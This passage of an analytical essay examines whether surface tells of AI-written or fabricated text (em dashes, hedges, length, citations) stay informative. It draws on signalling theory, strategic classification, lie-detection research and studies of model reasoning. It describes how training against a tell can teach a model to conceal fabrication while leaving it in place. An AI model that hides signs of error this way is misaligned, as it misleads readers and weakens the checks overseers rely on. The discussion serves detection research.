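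Czuma tested the link with AI in two ways. He first split the preprints from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date to see whether em dashes were already becoming more common, and found almost no change. He then looked at acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot but which a general change in typography should also have affected. The share of acknowledgments with an em dash rose only from 0.22% to 0.46%.

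Czuma attributes the slow start mainly to the time researchers took to adopt chatbots and to improvements in the models. But "delve" had already become more than four times as common in MDPI articles by 2023, so many researchers were probably using chatbots by then. Many of them were using GPT-3.5, which did not yet overuse em dashes if Goedecke is right, and this may also help explain the slow start.

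On the wider web, vocabulary and punctuation have recently moved in different directions. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the source of Pew's count, give these rates per 10,000 words:

| | January 2023 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-typical vocabulary | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

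The fall in vocabulary may be the start of a decline, but a similar dip in 2024 reversed within a year. The data would also be slow to show a decline, because each count covers pages published at any time since ChatGPT's release. The figures for January 2026 still include pages from 2023. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

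### Why a count cannot show which tells persist

In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) looked for words that became more common and then less common in computer science abstracts. They took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in each of nine overlapping three-year periods. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. Authors may have edited the words out to avoid suspicion, or newer models may have used them less, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

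A falling count also doesn't mean that people are using language models less. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' mathematical model, writers choose how much work to give a language model and how much to edit the feature that a detector looks for. The detector never makes the feature more common, but it can lead some writers to use the language model more. Since they will be editing out the feature anyway, they have more reason to use the language model for what it does well.

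Human imitation complicates the counts further. If models write a share a of all text, the rate at which a word appears is

(1 − a) × h + a × m × (1 − e)

where h is the human rate, m is the models' rate and e is the share of the models' uses that people edit out. The following invented figures, per 10,000 words, show how different changes can produce the same total.

| | Share written by models | Human rate | Models' rate after editing | Overall rate | Share of uses that come from models |
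|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 53% |
| Models change, or users edit | 30% | 5 | 20 | 9.5 | 63% |
| Models change and people imitate | 30% | 11.4 | 5 | 9.5 | 16% |

In the second row, developers may have reduced the models' rate from 50 to 20, or users may have deleted 60% of the models' uses. The overall rate is the same as before because the models' share of the text has tripled. The word is still a tell, and a given use of it is slightly more likely to come from a model than it was at first. In the third row, the overall rate is again the same, but finding the word now makes machine authorship less likely, because models write 30% of the text and account for only 16% of the uses.

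Freeburg and Druck tested the models directly, which isolates their default habits, while Yakura and colleagues studied unscripted speech, which isolates imitation. Authors' disclosures of AI use give a rough idea of how well a tell works in finished documents. In 2025, 32.1% of the medRxiv preprints that disclosed using AI in writing had an em dash in the discussion, against 19.9% of the rest. Some authors in the second group will have used AI without disclosing it, which makes the tell look weaker than it is. Even so, about two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use had no em dash in the discussion.

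## The case that survival depends on what the tell is tied to

An author can delete "delve" from a draft in a second, but replacing an invented reference with a real one that supports the same claim takes longer, and may be impossible if the claim is false. According to the third position, this difference determines which tells last. A tell of fabrication survives if removing it takes an unreliable source more effort than looking reliable is worth. The same applies to signs of reliability, such as a working reference, because their absence is a tell.

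Long before chatbots existed, economists and biologists developed versions of this rule to explain why employers trust diplomas and why stags back down from a rival's roar.

### Why a diploma can be informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity before hiring them. One group of applicants produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education does not change what they produce, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group only y/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants will not get that much education if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if y* is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer keeps finding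 that the more educated hires are more productive, as it expected.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more productive people. That difference alone is not enough to make the signal separate the two groups. If the education threshold y* is 0.5, education costs less productive applicants twice as much as the others, but everyone gets it because the benefit still exceeds the cost.

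The same arithmetic works for text. Suppose a source gains 1 when readers believe an answer, and readers believe only answers with a certain sign. If adding the sign reduces that gain by 0.2 for a sound answer and by 3 for a fabricated one, the source gains 0.8 by adding it to a sound answer and loses 2 by adding it to a fabricated one. Only sound answers carry the sign, so readers are right to trust it. This is a separating equilibrium. If the reduction for a fabricated answer is only 0.3, the source gains 0.7 by adding the sign there too, so every answer carries it. This is a pooling equilibrium. If 200 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, 20% of the answers with the sign are now fabricated, the same share a reader would expect without looking at it.

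There are also cases in between. Suppose the sign's value is proportional to the share of answers carrying it that are sound, because readers trust it less as that share falls. If faking the sign is worthwhile only while its value exceeds 0.9, the sign will spread among fabrications until the share drops to 90%, when about 89 of the 200 fabrications carry it.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest. Each sender had a hidden quality, high or low, and chose one of two symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. When the two symbols cost the same, 49% of the senders' choices were honest. When the stronger symbol cost every sender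 1,500 forints more, 56% were honest. When it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more and high-quality senders 200 more, 71% were honest.

The experiment also varied whether high-quality senders paid to use the stronger symbol, used it for free or received money for using it. This made no significant difference, contrary to the handicap principle, the idea long held by biologists that a signal must be wasteful to be honest. What matters is how much a cheat would lose by using the signal. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reached the same conclusion mathematically. Even with the right incentives, receivers in the experiment made the right decision only 58% of the time, because twenty rounds were not enough for high- and low-quality senders to settle fully on different symbols.

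### Cues, signals and indices

In biology, a cue is anything an observer can use to infer something hidden. *Signals, cues and meaning* defines a signal as a cue that evolved to inform or that someone intends to be informative. A surface tell starts out as a cue, because nobody taught models to write "experts argue" as a warning that they had no source. Once a scorer penalizes the phrase, the penalty begins to determine how often the model uses it, and the phrase may become a weaker sign that a source is missing.

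Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, studied what happens to a cue when exaggerating it becomes beneficial. In one of their examples, the tail length that is best for a male bird's flight increases with his quality at a rate β. When females begin to prefer longer tails, all males except those of the lowest quality grow tails longer than is best for flight. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the excess approaches 1/β as quality increases, which is half a unit if β is 2 and two units if β is 0.5. When β is large, a poor-quality male would have to grow a tail far longer than is best for his own flight to match a better male, so good males need little exaggeration to stand out.

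Tail length stays informative in this model as long as there is some link, however shallow. But this assumes that a male does worse the further his tail is from the length that is best for him. Adding "clearly" to a doubtful sentence carries no comparable penalty.

Some signals are harder to fake because of how the animal produces them. A weak stag can roar fast but soon exhausts itself. The lowest resonant frequency of a stag's roar tracks its body weight and is almost impossible to fake, according to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*. Biologists call a signal like this frequency an index. (Spence uses "index" for traits that applicants cannot choose, such as age.) Indices also include signals that a sender can produce only if it has certain knowledge, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication. A password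 is a human example.

The textbook contrasts these with conventional signals, which take no effort to produce and get their meaning from agreement. When sender and receiver have conflicting interests, such signals stay reliable only if receivers test them and punish bluffs. A hedge is a conventional signal because "probably" takes no more effort to write or delete in a false answer than in a true one.

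### Gaming the rule or meeting it

Computer scientists study the same problem from the rule-setter's side. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's game, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule can change what the Jury sees. The Contestant scores 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, and loses points for making a change, so it makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance if it loses fewer than 2 points by doing so.

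The Jury can allow for this by raising the bar. Suppose each extra book costs 0.05, and the school wants families who already had more than 100 books. It should set the bar at 140. A family with 100 books would have to spend 2 to reach the bar, which is all that admission is worth to it, so it would gain nothing. A family with 101 would spend only 1.95, so it will buy the books. The rule accepts the right families, although many of them have to buy books nobody will read. If books were free, every family could clear any bar, and the school would learn nothing from the number of books. Phrases in a model's answer are close to this last case, because the model can change them with little effort.

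Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard to give up, because removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. Even with rough estimates of how hard each feature was to give up, their classifier did better than a standard one when there was a small amount of gaming. The method does not extend easily to every way of modeling this difficulty. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives evidence that even a locally optimal one is hard to find.

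The Jury can also make faking less worthwhile. In the pooling example, faking the sign reduces the source's payoff by 0.3. If readers check one answer in ten, and being exposed reduces the payoff by another 10, the expected loss from faking rises to 1.3 and the source does better not to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that research in this field has neglected the risk of an audit.

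In Hardt and colleagues' game, buying books never makes a child a better student. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, also consider changes that do help. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions will change the company's decision but not the applicants' skill. Miller and colleagues say that a rule rewards improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and gaming if not. By this definition, correction is improvement and concealment is gaming.

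Vague sourcing is probably an effect of having no source, but penalizing an effect can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to change it is to change its cause. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature X raises quality Y, Y raises a sign Z, and the rule rewards only Z. In their formula, average quality changes by −C, where C describes how the effort of changing X interacts with the effort of changing Z. If C is 0, people raise Z alone and quality stays the same, but if C is −0.75, changing both together takes less effort and quality rises by 0.75. Similarly, a model with a search tool might stop writing "experts argue" because it has found the expert. Without the tool, it may only be able to drop the phrase or leave out the claim.

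Miller and colleagues also proved that any general method for designing rules that reward improvement could be used to work out which features cause which. Observational data alone is generally not enough to do that. So a developer who knows only that a phrase and fabrications tend to occur together cannot tell whether penalizing the phrase will reduce the fabrications or just make them harder to spot.

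### Human lying as a test case

People who lie have reasons to hide it, so cues to lying that are easy to suppress should be weak. The standard review, *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003), combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of the cues had no relation to lying and that most of the rest were weak. It also puts people's accuracy at telling lies from truths at about 54%.

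Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as d, the difference between the averages for liars and truth tellers, measured in standard deviations. *To freeze or not to freeze* lists the only three body movement cues that DePaulo and colleagues found significant: gestures that accompany speech (−0.14), fidgeting (0.16) and raising the chin (0.25). If the measurements are normally distributed, a d of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reports that a later review of nine vocal and verbal cues found only two reliable ones, a higher pitch (0.27) and a slower response (0.18).

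What people say is a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave. Observers were right 52% of the time when they could only see a speaker and 63% of the time when they could only hear one. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* offers an explanation. Liars and truth tellers both try to look calm, so their behaviour is similar. But when they talk, truth tellers "tell it all", while liars keep their stories simple and avoid details that could incriminate them. This fits signalling theory, because a detail that someone might check is riskier for a liar than for a truth teller.

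Even this evidence is disputed. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes simulations by Luke, which found that the published data are what we would expect if no cue helped people spot lies and journals slightly favoured significant results. The more often researchers had studied a cue, the weaker the evidence for it was. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* replies that nearly all the studies in DePaulo and colleagues' review date from 1970 to 1997, when research concentrated on behaviour and voice, and that reanalyses of this data miss dozens of later studies of verbal content.

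Combining cues has not solved the problem. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that a set of cues, including tentative words such as "maybe" and "I guess", distinguished sincere from deceptive public appeals with 90% accuracy in the original research but failed on new cases. Hedging may therefore be as fragile a clue in people as it is in chatbots.

DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were more pronounced when liars were motivated to succeed, which counts against the idea that pressure removes tells. But this may not apply to models, because a liar in an experiment gets little practice, while a model in training gets thousands of scored attempts.

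The results about detail do not apply to models either. A human liar has to invent a detail, remember it and risk someone checking it, but a model can write "37.4%" as easily as "about a third". Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not another. Likewise, detail can be evidence of truth in a witness's story without being evidence of truth in a chatbot's answer.

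### What hedges, dates and references cost a model

Tuition and the effort of roaring can make signals hard for people and animals to fake. For a model, the closest equivalent is the KL divergence needed to spread a feature from a share p of its answers to all of them, which is at least −log p. A feature is therefore easier to fake the more common it already is in fabricated answers.

Suppose a model can answer some questions but can only fabricate answers to the others, and a developer rewards a feature with either one point or four. The calculation uses the ideal formula with β = 0.5. The starting shares for hedges come from Sadi and colleagues' test of five models, and the other starting shares are invented.

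| Rewarded feature | Fabricated answers: start | After 1 point | After 4 points | Sound answers: start | After 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 75% | 96% | over 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Confident tone | 60% | 92% | over 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Exact date | 30% | 76% | over 99% | 70% | 95% |
| Reference that resolves | 1% | 7% | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Reference that supports the claim | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% |

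Hedges are the first sign to disappear under training, since most wrong answers had none to begin with. A confident tone is nearly as easy to change. A developer could make both informative by scoring the model on whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but that score would depend on the facts as well as the wording.

Training a model to give an exact date also takes little KL divergence, but training it to give the right date takes much more. If a model knows the year of an event but has no idea of the day, its guess is right about once in 365 attempts, and making it always right requires a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. A scorer that checks dates can push the model to do this, but the model then has to learn the date, so the training corrects the error.

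A reference resolves if its link or identifier leads to a real document. In the example, this feature separates sound answers from fabricated ones after a small reward but not after a large one, because the model learns to attach real documents to invented claims. A reference that supports the claim behaves like an index, because no fabricated answer has one and reweighting cannot raise a share of zero. In practice the share would be slightly above zero, since real sources can be wrong. Checking either feature means looking beyond the wording, so neither is a surface tell. Among the features in the table, those a reader can judge from the text alone fail first.

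By this reasoning, any single tell of machine authorship should be easy to remove, since a sentence rarely needs an em dash or the word "delve". Removing many at once is harder. If each of 100 independent habits is absent from 90% of a model's texts, eliminating one requires a KL divergence of at least 0.11 nats from the original model, while eliminating all of them requires at least 10.5. This may be why newer models have lost their famous tells but remain recognizable.

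### Learning is a cost that a model pays once

The main objection is that the effort behind these signs is unlike the effort in Spence's example. Each student has to earn a degree, and each stag has to do its own roaring. For a model, the effort comes mainly during training. Once it has learned to leave out "I think", it can do so in millions of answers with almost no further effort. How hard a sign is to produce also depends on scale and training method. A small model may rarely produce a reference that resolves, while a larger model may have memorized thousands, and one with a search tool can find a real paper on almost any subject. A sign that separates sound answers from fabricated ones today could therefore stop doing so with the next release.

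The best reply is that a model can learn a rule about wording once and apply it to every question, but it has to learn many facts one at a time. Learning when one treaty was signed does not reveal the date of the next, so a sign of reliability that requires the right date remains hard to produce for every date the model does not know. Search makes such signs easier to produce, but it also makes sound answers easier to give. The sign remains useful if a supporting source is still harder to find for a fabricated answer than for a sound one, as it is when no source for the fabricated claim exists.

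This reply does not show that a reference is a sign of reliability just because the cited paper exists. Attaching a real paper to any claim is a general skill, and search makes it easy. The existence of a cited paper may therefore become less informative as models improve, even if they invent fewer references.

The theory also risks being circular, because it would fit any outcome if the only evidence that a tell was hard to remove were that it survived. A developer can avoid this by sampling a model's fabricated answers before training and counting how many already lack the tell. If the theory is right, tells that are often missing at the start should disappear sooner under the same penalty than tells that are rarely missing. The count is only a rough guide, because it treats each question separately, while training changes many answers at once, as the spread of ChatGPT's goblins showed.

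## Do the cues people notice track error in the first place?

Penalizing a surface sign in training can make it useless only if it indicated errors beforehand. If readers trust long answers but length was never related to accuracy, they lose nothing when a model learns to write shorter ones. So it matters which features correlated with errors in models as released, and whether readers rely on those features.

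Most of the evidence is about wrong answers in general rather than fabrications. A cue that tracks algebra mistakes may not track invented references.

### Words of doubt in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) searched this text for signs of error in two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved about 70% of 4,428 maths problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, but only about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, then an extremely hard test of expert knowledge.

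For each common word, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the model's accuracy on responses whose reasoning contained the word by its average accuracy on that benchmark. A ratio below 1 means responses containing the word were wrong more often than average. Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, the ratio was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.77 for "likely" and "probably". No word reliably indicated a correct answer. Only "so" had a ratio above 1 for both models on both benchmarks, probably by chance.

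Such a ratio is more useful when the starting accuracy is high. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" on Omni-MATH, its ratio was 0.42, so it was right about 30% of the time instead of 72.5%, which is a serious warning. For Claude the ratio was 0.80, which means about 55% instead of 69%. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1's ratio of 0.69 means a drop only from about 9% to 6%, and a sensible reader would have distrusted the answer anyway. The estimates for this harder test are also rough. If a word appears in 300 responses and 9% are right, its ratio depends on only 27 right answers.

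Ordinary hedges were much weaker signs of error than "guess" and "stuck". The share of sentences containing a hedge correlated with accuracy at −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and at −0.10 and −0.04 on the harder test. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. This may be partly because the list of hedges included words such as "would" and "often", which frequently express no doubt.

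Reasoning length predicted errors only on Omni-MATH, the easier benchmark. Each additional 1,000 words of reasoning there was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude. There was no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using the 25 words most consistently linked to errors, along with length, hedging and changes in emotional tone. The network's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.35 on Omni-MATH and 0.23 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The test sets held equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it judged at most about 68% and 61% of answers correctly. The models' own confidence ratings, given as percentages, were far less predictive, scoring 0.07 and 0.09. A crude rule that rejects any answer whose reasoning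 contains one of the five worst words did nearly as well as the network, at 0.31 and 0.22.

Some of this success probably comes from words that indicate the kind of question. The 25 words include "four", "positions" and "structure", which have nothing to do with doubt but may be common in problems that these models often get wrong. Likewise, words such as "equation" went with right answers on Humanity's Last Exam because both models did better on its maths questions. The network kept some of its predictive power when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other (0.24 and 0.26), but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had chosen the 25 words based on their record on both benchmarks, so the test was not independent.

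### Explanations written after the fact

Readers more often see a short justification than a full record of reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers said in maths lessons by teaching move, such as restating a student's words or pressing for a reason, and briefly explain each label. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from the words of the explanation alone whether the label matched the one given by human experts. They kept a fifth of the 30,300 labels for testing.

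The best classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83. Precision and recall appear to refer to correct labels, because Ahtisham and colleagues say that high recall reduces the risk of discarding valid ones. If so, their figures imply that about 54% of the labels were correct and that a classifier that accepted every label would have scored 0.70. They also imply that the best classifier flagged about 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones. It detected errors far better than unprompted hedges, which flagged about a quarter of wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' test.

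But the classifier used every word, not just the hedges, and many of the useful words concerned content. Explanations of correct "restating" labels tended to contain "verbatim" or "exactly". A typical faulty explanation described the teacher as "changing the words", which is not restating. Anyone who knew the definitions could have rejected that label by reading the explanation. The test may also have been too easy, because several models labelled the same remarks and a random split can put one model's explanation of a remark in the training data and another's in the test.

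Ahtisham and colleagues also counted words by type. They report that faulty explanations were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". Correct explanations had more causal words, such as "because", but a reader would rarely see one in any single explanation, since the rates were only 0.18 per 100 words in correct explanations and 0.12 in faulty ones. For most of the teaching moves, correct explanations were shorter.

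Counting hedges can also mislead. Ahtisham and colleagues illustrate how a wrong explanation "leaks uncertainty" with one in which a teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. That "might" is part of the lesson and expresses no doubt about the label, but a word count would still include it as a hedge.

The classifier's F1 also varied by model, exceeding 0.85 for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 but reaching only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose faulty explanations read more like its correct ones.

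### Phrases that go with confidence

A word can reflect how sure a model is without indicating whether it is right. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied how wording relates to confidence. They gave nine models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, let each model reason, and then appended "So, the answer is". They measured confidence as the probability the model then gave its preferred option, and used regression to find the phrases of one to five words that best predicted it.

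In a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen model, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" with lower confidence. A human reader would probably have expected "maybe" to indicate lower confidence. A separate regression on accuracy gave no weight to several of the phrases that best predicted the model's confidence, such as "looking options" (the method dropped short words like "at" and "the").

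Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in seven of the nine models. They conclude that the phrases affect confidence and that suppressing them does not hurt performance. But one model's accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, while another's rose from 27% to 50%. Telling the models to use the phrases more should have made calibration worse, but it improved in five of the nine. Any change to the instructions may have altered how the models reasoned, so the experiment is weak evidence that the phrases themselves were responsible.

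### A hedge has no fixed value

Suppose a reader notices that a chatbot is right 60% of the time when it says "probably" about geography. The observation is useful for law or medicine only if "probably" has a similar value there. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. They prompted the models to express their confidence in words, and gave each phrase a value:

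value of a phrase = right answers containing the phrase / all answers containing the phrase

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test on 13 newer models and 11 datasets, but measured the model's internal confidence in place of accuracy. They asked each question repeatedly and used another model to judge whether the new answers contradicted the original sentence. If 3 of 20 new answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.85. The value of a phrase is then the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. (A model that repeats the same false date every time gets full marks for confidence, so a hedge could be perfectly consistent by this measure and still give no warning of a fabrication.)

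Each study used seven measures of stability, most of which have a counterpart in the other study. The table gives averages across models. The first three rows are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1, though the two studies calculate them slightly differently. The next two are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and the last three are correlations.

| Measure | Liu and colleagues: accuracy | Liu and Cohan: internal confidence |
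|---|---|---|
| Error when using a phrase's value on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Error when using it on a different dataset | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Error of the percentages that models state when asked | 0.17 | not measured |
| Variation in one phrase's value across datasets | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Variation between phrases within one dataset | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between datasets on the ranking of phrases | 0.21 | 0.73 |
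| Correlation between phrases' values and the model's accuracy on each dataset | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between phrases' values and how well the model's wording, as people read it, matches its internal confidence | not measured | −0.07 |

The two rows on variation are the strongest evidence against using hedges to detect error. If phrases have an average value of 70%, the first study's figures imply that a given phrase typically varies by about 16 percentage points between datasets, while different phrases in the same dataset differ by about 14. Knowing what the question is about therefore tells a reader roughly as much as knowing which hedge the model chose. The correlation of 0.76 also supports this, because answers with any given phrase tend to be more accurate when the questions are easier.

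Models are fairly consistent about whether to hedge but much less consistent about which hedge they use. Liu and colleagues found that a phrase that ranked high on one dataset often ranked low on another. Liu and Cohan found that rankings mostly held, but they counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed the same for one small model. A reader can reasonably treat "probably" as a sign of lower confidence than a flat statement, but has little basis for assuming that it signals more confidence than "perhaps".

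More capable models were somewhat more stable in both studies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between a model's overall accuracy and how much its phrases' values varied across datasets, though with only seven models. In Liu and Cohan's test, however, some of the newest models also distinguished least between phrases. The variation between phrases was only 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their hedges were stable partly because the phrases all meant nearly the same thing.

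Readers may also introduce error by interpreting a hedge differently from how the model uses it. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) give the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% when a reader assumes about 65%.

### Readers trust longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that each answer from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was right. Each person judged a model's answers to 40 questions. Most of them didn't know the subjects well, so they had to rely mainly on the wording.

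In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. These probabilities thus contained information about the models' errors that readers did not get from the text. The experiment does not show whether the wording lacked this information or readers overlooked it, since either would produce a low score.

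The second experiment varied the explanations. The models had to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Each question appeared in all nine versions, which were spread across different participants. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants trusted the answers more when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none,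 and the data favoured no real difference.

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues shows that readers use length as a cue. It doesn't show that length is uninformative in ordinary use, because the experimenters chose the lengths without regard to accuracy. Studies of models' own explanations are better evidence on that question. Correct explanations were mostly shorter in Ahtisham and colleagues' data, and longer reasoning went with errors on Omni-MATH. These texts differ in kind from the explanations in the Steyvers experiment, but where length was informative, greater length was a sign of error, not of accuracy as readers assume.

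Readers did lower their estimates when the model said "not sure" and raise them when it said "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, keeping only those where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, readers' calibration and their ability to pick out wrong answers both improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because recognizing a doubtful answer is easier than finding a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time.

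### Readers trust citations they do not open

A citation is a surface sign as long as nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some, the links led to search results relevant to the answer, while for others the program picked links at random from earlier participants' questions.

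The chatbot, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, wrote each answer before the program looked for pages to cite, so the citations could not have improved the answers. Yet average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. This small effect may be less certain than it looks, because they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

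Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence is weak. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, which leaves an advantage of about 0.13 points over answers with no citations. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for cases where participants checked a random citation, and they found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

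Checking a citation only required moving the mouse over its number to see the web address, but participants did this for just 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Those who checked more tended to give lower ratings, perhaps because skeptical people check more. Seeing a random link did not noticeably reduce participants' trust in later answers.

The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether answers with citations are right more often when a model supplies its own. It does show that readers gave credit for citations without checking what they were.

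### The claim about 34% more confident language

Web searches turned up no original study behind a popular statistic that links confident wording to error. The statistic is that models are 34% more likely to use phrases such as "definitely" and "certainly" when their information is incorrect. Yaseen gives it without a source in *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a post on a site for programmers. Yaseen also writes that models make things up "with no change in tone whatsoever", which cannot be true if the tone becomes more confident.

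Even if the number were right, the cue would be weak. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and a phrase is 1.34 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, then about 25% of the answers containing that phrase are wrong. If the phrase appears in 30% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.55, about as poor as that of hedges.

The better evidence doesn't support the claim that confident wording signals error. Sadi and colleagues found that answers without a hedge were wrong less often than answers with one. This is not a direct test, because an unhedged answer need not contain a word like "definitely", but if confidence were strongly linked to error, unhedged answers should have tended to be wrong more often. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary of their two models for words linked to errors and found that the strongest links were with words expressing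 doubt or difficulty.

### How much a penalty could destroy

Of the popular cues, hedging is the most likely to have carried information about errors in models as released. Losing it would still matter only a little, because so few of the wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' test contained hedging.

Losing length and citations as cues might even help readers. Readers trusted long explanations more than their accuracy justified, so training a model to be brief could make that trust better calibrated without making the answers more accurate. Training on readers' approval could have the opposite effect if raters prefer longer answers with citations.

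Losing the cues in the written reasoning would matter more, because words such as "guess" and "stuck" predicted errors there better than the models' own stated confidence did. Many readers never look at that text, but a program can check all of it, and the crude rule based on five words needs no access to the model's internals. The rule would also be easy to defeat, because a model could stop using those words and still get stuck.

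## Does training to please readers remove the warning signs?

Training can remove a model's hedges without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers scores the model's output. If people mark down answers that sound doubtful, the reward model will probably learn to do the same. The trained model will then hedge less, whether or not its answers have become more accurate. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but seldom all in one experiment.

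### Raters mark down doubt

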